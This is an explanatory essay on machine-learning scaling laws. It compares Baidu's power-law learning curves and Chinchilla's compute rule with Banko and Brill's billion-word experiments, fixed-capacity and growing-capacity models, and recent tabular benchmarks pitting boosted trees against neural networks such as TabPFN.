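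Both companies came late to the mathematics. Hestness and colleagues trace power-law learning curves to theoretical work of the late 1980s and early 1990s, including a 1992 paper by Shun-ichi Amari and two co-authors. That work also predicted that error would level off once a model ran out of capacity. The exponents it predicted were typically −0.5 or −1. With an exponent of −0.5, four times the data halves the expected error, as when estimating a coin's bias by counting heads. Real tasks turned out to need far more data. A company that relied on this exponent would have expected to halve its next-word loss with four times the data, but Baidu's measurements pointed to 39,000 times. Planning a large training run therefore required measured exponents, even though theorists had the formula decades before Ng drew his curve.

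### Are the gains continuing?

Many people expected the line to bend soon after 2020. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had thought gains might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he reported that OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion, was still on the predicted curve. Chinchilla's budget rule has also lasted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* says its results give "renewed confidence in Chinchilla as a durable guide". Some developers now deliberately train on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, partly because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

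This makes the supply of text more pressing. Under Hoffmann's rule, 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute would require 100 times its data, or 140 trillion tokens, which is about 100 trillion words. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the internet could supply hundreds of trillions of words, but that much of it is repetitive or written to rank well in search engines. *Headroom for AI development* states that organisations have already exhausted the natural sources of high-quality text, but it is a commentary and gives no count. A shortage would stop the model from moving further along the horizontal axis, but it would not show that the power law had failed.

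Amodei bets that developers will get around the limit, either with model-generated text or with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go above human level this way, by playing against itself without human examples. Amodei also said that each of these newer stages of training follows similar scaling laws wherever his company has measured it. In a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei*, he said "a country of geniuses in a data center" was only a few years away. Anthropic's business depends on his being right, though he has been right about scaling for about a decade. Sara Hooker, a former head of the research group Cohere Labs, is more doubtful. MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism* discusses her essay "On the slow death of scaling".

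*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a researcher's blog post from August 2026, argues that gains continue only if the data contains an almost continuous supply of harder and rarer patterns, the network can represent them, and the training method stays stable as everything grows. According to the post, simpler training methods do not stay stable, and large-scale training became possible only with a newer method, Adam. Baidu's character-level models had nearly the same exponent with Adam as with a simpler method, but they were tiny by current standards. The data condition is the hardest to meet with generated text, because a model that has not yet learned the rare patterns cannot easily write examples of them. Self-play avoids this problem in Go because the rules decide who won, but most writing has no comparable rules for judging the result.

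## Whether older algorithms stop improving with more data

Older algorithms kept improving up to a billion words of training text in a well-known test that predates Ng's drawing of the flat line. The test appears in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001). Banko and Brill were working at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker. They considered inventing new algorithms and features, but decided to first try training existing methods on much more text.

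The task was to fill a blank in a sentence by choosing between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". Any well-edited text contains the right answers, so nobody had to label examples by hand. Earlier researchers had trained on a million words at most. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and tested on a separate million words from the Wall Street Journal that they kept out of the training text.

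They compared four algorithms. The memory-based learner picks the word that appeared most often between the same two neighbours. Naive Bayes counts how often each nearby word occurs with each candidate and combines the counts as if the nearby words were independent. The perceptron and winnow give every nearby word a weight and correct the weights after a mistake, the perceptron by adding and winnow by multiplying.

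The accuracy of all four algorithms, averaged over ten sets of confusable words, rose in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of text. The paper shows most of its results as plots, but it gives numbers for two pairs of words in its experiments with naive Bayes.

| Word pair | Accuracy, 1 million words | Accuracy, 1 billion words | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| then / than | 96.24% | 98.78% | 68% |
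| among / between | 81.83% | 90.21% | 46% |

A power law through each pair of figures would have an exponent of about −0.16 for "then" versus "than" and −0.09 for "among" versus "between". Baidu's neural networks had exponents of −0.13 for translation and −0.09 for predicting characters, so on this evidence a simple counting method from before deep learning improved about as fast as they did. Two points can't establish a power law, and the tasks are different, but the plotted curves show no plateau.

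*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, also shows how easily a learning curve can seem to plateau when it hasn't. They trained winnow on up to a million words and plotted its accuracy on linear axes. The curve flattens, and they note that readers might expect only minor gains from more text. When they extended the plot to a billion words on a logarithmic axis, the gains were large. Someone who had stopped at a million words could have honestly concluded that performance levels off, as it does in Ng's curve for older algorithms.

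### What Ng took from the chart

In the companion paper, the worst algorithm trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on 1 million. This result is the basis for the motto in Ng's 2013 slides that whoever has the most data wins. More data helps every algorithm in Banko and Brill's chart, but older algorithms level off in Ng's later drawing. If they do level off, a company that collects more data but keeps its old software gains almost nothing, and the winner also needs a large network.

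One of Banko and Brill's findings does fit Ng's drawing. The memory-based learner was among the best with a million words of training data and the worst with a billion, so the ranking of algorithms depended on the amount of data. They warned that comparisons made on small training sets might not hold on large ones.

Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, estimated how often individual words occur and found that some estimates had still not settled after a billion words. They concluded that researchers needed better statistical models as well as larger corpora. Their test concerns word frequencies, so it doesn't contradict the rising accuracy curves, but it does count against the motto.

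The companion paper's analysis of errors also suggests a limit. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the mistakes that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained an informative word that was absent from winnow's training text, which more text might fix. In another 42%, the nearby words did not show which word was correct, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", where "your king" is also good English until the sentence continues. The remaining 1% were errors in the newspaper. If the sample was typical, more text could remove a little over half of winnow's remaining errors, and its curve would then level off without better features.

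### Fixed and growing capacity

The best explanation for these rising curves is that the models grew along with the data. New text contains new words and phrases, and each one adds a weight to winnow and a stored count to the memory-based learner. Hestness and colleagues estimate that the size of both models grew as the 0.72 power of the amount of data, so a thousand times as much text made them about 145 times larger. Baidu's best networks for next-word prediction grew at nearly the same rate.

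Logistic regression with 50 fixed features has 51 parameters, one per feature and a constant, whether it learns from a thousand examples or a billion. More data makes the estimates of those parameters more precise, but once they have settled, the error stays at the lowest level the model can reach. Ng's flat line correctly describes this case and also that of a neural network of fixed size. Baidu's small speech networks, for example, levelled off with more data.

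Some of the oldest methods have no fixed size at all. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training example and labels a new one by a vote among the few most similar. Kernel methods, which include many SVMs, work on a related principle. They compute

f(x) = b + a₁K(x₁, x) + a₂K(x₂, x) + … + aₘK(xₘ, x)

where K measures how similar the new input x is to each of the m training examples, and training sets the weights a and the constant b. The formula has room for one weight per example, so the model can represent more complicated patterns as data accumulates. Ng lists the SVM among the older algorithms that plateau. That fits a linear SVM on fixed features, but there is no such reason for an SVM with a flexible kernel to plateau at the same point.

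In practice, computing limits usually stop these methods from using more data. For a million training examples, comparing every example with every other produces a trillion similarities, which would take up about four terabytes at four bytes each. Banko and Brill hit a similar limit in the companion paper, where they could not run one of the five algorithms on more than 100 million words. That algorithm's line ends there without having flattened.

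In an invented example, a fixed model's error is 0.1 + 0.5m^−0.5 and a growing model's error is m^−0.2, where m is the number of training examples. The fixed model has lower error until m becomes large enough for the growing model to overtake it.

| Training examples | Error of the fixed model | Error of the growing model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.105 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1005 | 0.063 |

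The fixed model learns faster at first but can never get below 0.1, and the lines cross a little before 100,000 examples. An engineer who compared the two on 10,000 examples would choose the fixed model, even though the growing model does better with a million. The table would look the same if the fixed model were a small neural network and the growing one a nearest-neighbour classifier from the 1950s.

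### Images and speech

Ng can fairly reply that he was describing what engineers saw. A growing model is useful only if its error falls fast enough, and nearest neighbours do badly on raw images. Two photographs of the same cat, one shifted slightly to the left, can differ in almost every pixel, so the program would need an enormous collection to reliably find a close match. Engineers designed features that ignored such shifts, but those features also limited what the model could learn, much as relying on nearby words limited winnow.

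In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the networks from Hinton's group were trained only on the contest's own images and left the right answer out of their five guesses about 16% of the time. The runner-up, which combined older classifiers on hand-designed features, did so about 26% of the time. Microsoft's speech networks from the same period had a similar lead over older methods.

These results compare finished systems at a single amount of data. They show that older methods performed worse than neural networks, but not that older methods had stopped improving with more data. They support the claim that, with the features and computers of the time, older methods got less out of large collections of images and speech than neural networks did. This claim is narrower than what Ng's drawing shows, but close to his wording that older algorithms "often" plateau.

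### Learning curves on tables

Much of the data that companies hold is in tables rather than images or speech, with a row for each customer and columns for things like age and income. Older algorithms have remained competitive longest on this kind of data. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured the learning curves of 28 algorithms on 265 classification datasets, starting with 16 examples and adding about 9% at each step.

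On the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, 5.9% of the curves were flat, meaning that the error hardly changed from the smallest training set to the largest. On the full collection, 8.5% were flat. These figures show that algorithms seldom learn nothing from more data, but they don't measure how often algorithms plateau, because a curve that falls steeply and then levels off does not count as flat.

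More data made performance worse surprisingly often in the collection. About 14% of the curves were irregular, either because the error rose somewhere or because the gains did not shrink steadily. In 7.1% of the curves, the error rose and had not recovered by the largest training set, a pattern that neither of Ng's lines shows.

| Algorithm | Share of irregular curves |
|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.9% |
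| Nearest neighbours | 3.8% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Linear SVM | 5.7% |
| SVM with a radial kernel | 15.8% |
| Small neural network | 27.9% |
| SVM with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

The statistical test could flag up to 5% of curves as irregular by chance, so the lowest figures may be noise. The small neural network was far less reliable than logistic regression, the standard example of a method that plateaus. Much of the network's trouble came from unscaled inputs, and Yan and colleagues largely fixed it by putting every column on a common scale. They used default settings throughout, so an engineer who tuned them would probably see fewer irregular curves.

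### Boosted trees against neural networks

Gradient-boosted trees, which date from around 2001, are the strongest of the older methods on tables. A decision tree sorts a row through a series of tests on its columns, and boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. An engineer with more data can add more trees, so the model's capacity isn't fixed. Boosted trees are therefore a harder test of Ng's flat line than logistic regression.

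*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 realistic prediction problems from 1,053 datasets. The best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees, but only after the researchers had tuned the settings and combined several versions of each model. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared models on thousands of tables without tuning. Of the 1,815 tables that all the models could handle, boosted trees did best on 31.6%, ordinary neural networks on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance, on 34.5%.

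The tables on which ordinary networks won had 8,260 rows on average, compared with 6,144 for those on which boosted trees won, a difference in the direction Ng's drawing would predict. But the tables on which networks won also had a larger share of columns holding categories instead of numbers, and Jiang and colleagues think networks handle such columns better, so size may not be the whole reason.

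*Beyond IID* (2026) provides a better test of the right-hand end of the curve. It compares 11 models on 142 tables with up to a million training rows. Pretrained networks like TabPFN were competitive or better up to 100,000 rows. Boosted trees, an older method, and ordinary neural networks led on larger tables, where Ng's drawing puts older methods furthest behind. The comparison is a little unfair to the pretrained networks, because the researchers ran only one of the three pretrained models above 100,000 rows and filled in the others' scores with those of a plain random forest, another tree method.

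Pretrained models have improved quickly since then. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, a leading version of boosted trees, on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders lose. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's report on its September release, ranks the new model first on seven benchmarks. On one of them, with 300 datasets, it beat CatBoost in 91% of comparisons. The company has an interest in favorable results, but it also concedes that tuned neural networks still do best on large tables. Neural networks now lead older methods on most of these benchmarks, ten years after Ng drew a curve showing such a lead.

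The way these models work makes it harder to separate old algorithms from new ones. Developers train TabPFN on millions of artificial tables. When given a real table, the model takes in all the training rows at once and predicts the new ones without changing its parameters. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites work that explains this process as a soft form of nearest neighbours with a learned measure of similarity. Like nearest neighbours, TabPFN also requires a lot of computation on large datasets. Prior Labs reports that beyond 128,000 training rows, computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so ten times the rows require a hundred times the computation.

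### Where examples are few

From 2021 Ng campaigned for what he called data-centric AI, in which engineers keep the model fixed and improve the data. Fortune covered the campaign (Kahn, 2022, *Deep learning pioneer Andrew Ng says companies should get ‘data-centric’*). In his 2022 interview with IEEE Spectrum, Ng said that 50 well-chosen examples can be enough to show a network what to learn. He also had a business reason to say so, because he was running the start-up Landing AI, which sold software to manufacturers, and a factory may have only a few dozen pictures of a rare defect (Gordon, 2021, *Don’t buy the ‘big data’ hype, says cofounder of Google Brain*).

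The argument makes sense in terms of the learning-curve formula, error = αm^β + γ, where collecting examples raises m. With an exponent of −0.3, a factory with 50 pictures would need 500 to halve the part of its model's error that more data can remove, and collecting them might take years. Correcting the labels on the existing 50 takes an afternoon and can lower α, because the model learns from less noisy labels. If two inspectors disagree about what counts as a scratch, agreeing on a rule can lower γ too.

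Banko and Brill had already measured how bad labels affect accuracy. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, let the classifiers label more text, and trained on the result. For "then" and "than", accuracy began at 96.24%. When they kept only the labels on which all ten classifiers agreed, accuracy rose to 97.15% with 100 million words but fell to 95.88% with 500 million. When they kept every label, it fell to 76.04% with 500 million words.

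The campaign mostly follows from the curve. Ng had always said that human effort decides the result when data is scarce, and he has since moved that effort from designing features to checking labels. But the campaign revises the horizontal axis, on which every example counts as equally useful, and drops the advice most people took from the curve, to collect more data and train a bigger network.

Pretrained models may change the left end of the chart more than the campaign did. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, TabPFN did best on the smallest tables, which averaged 2,773 rows, without features designed for each table. That is still far more data than the 20 examples in Ng's footnote or the 50 pictures in a factory.
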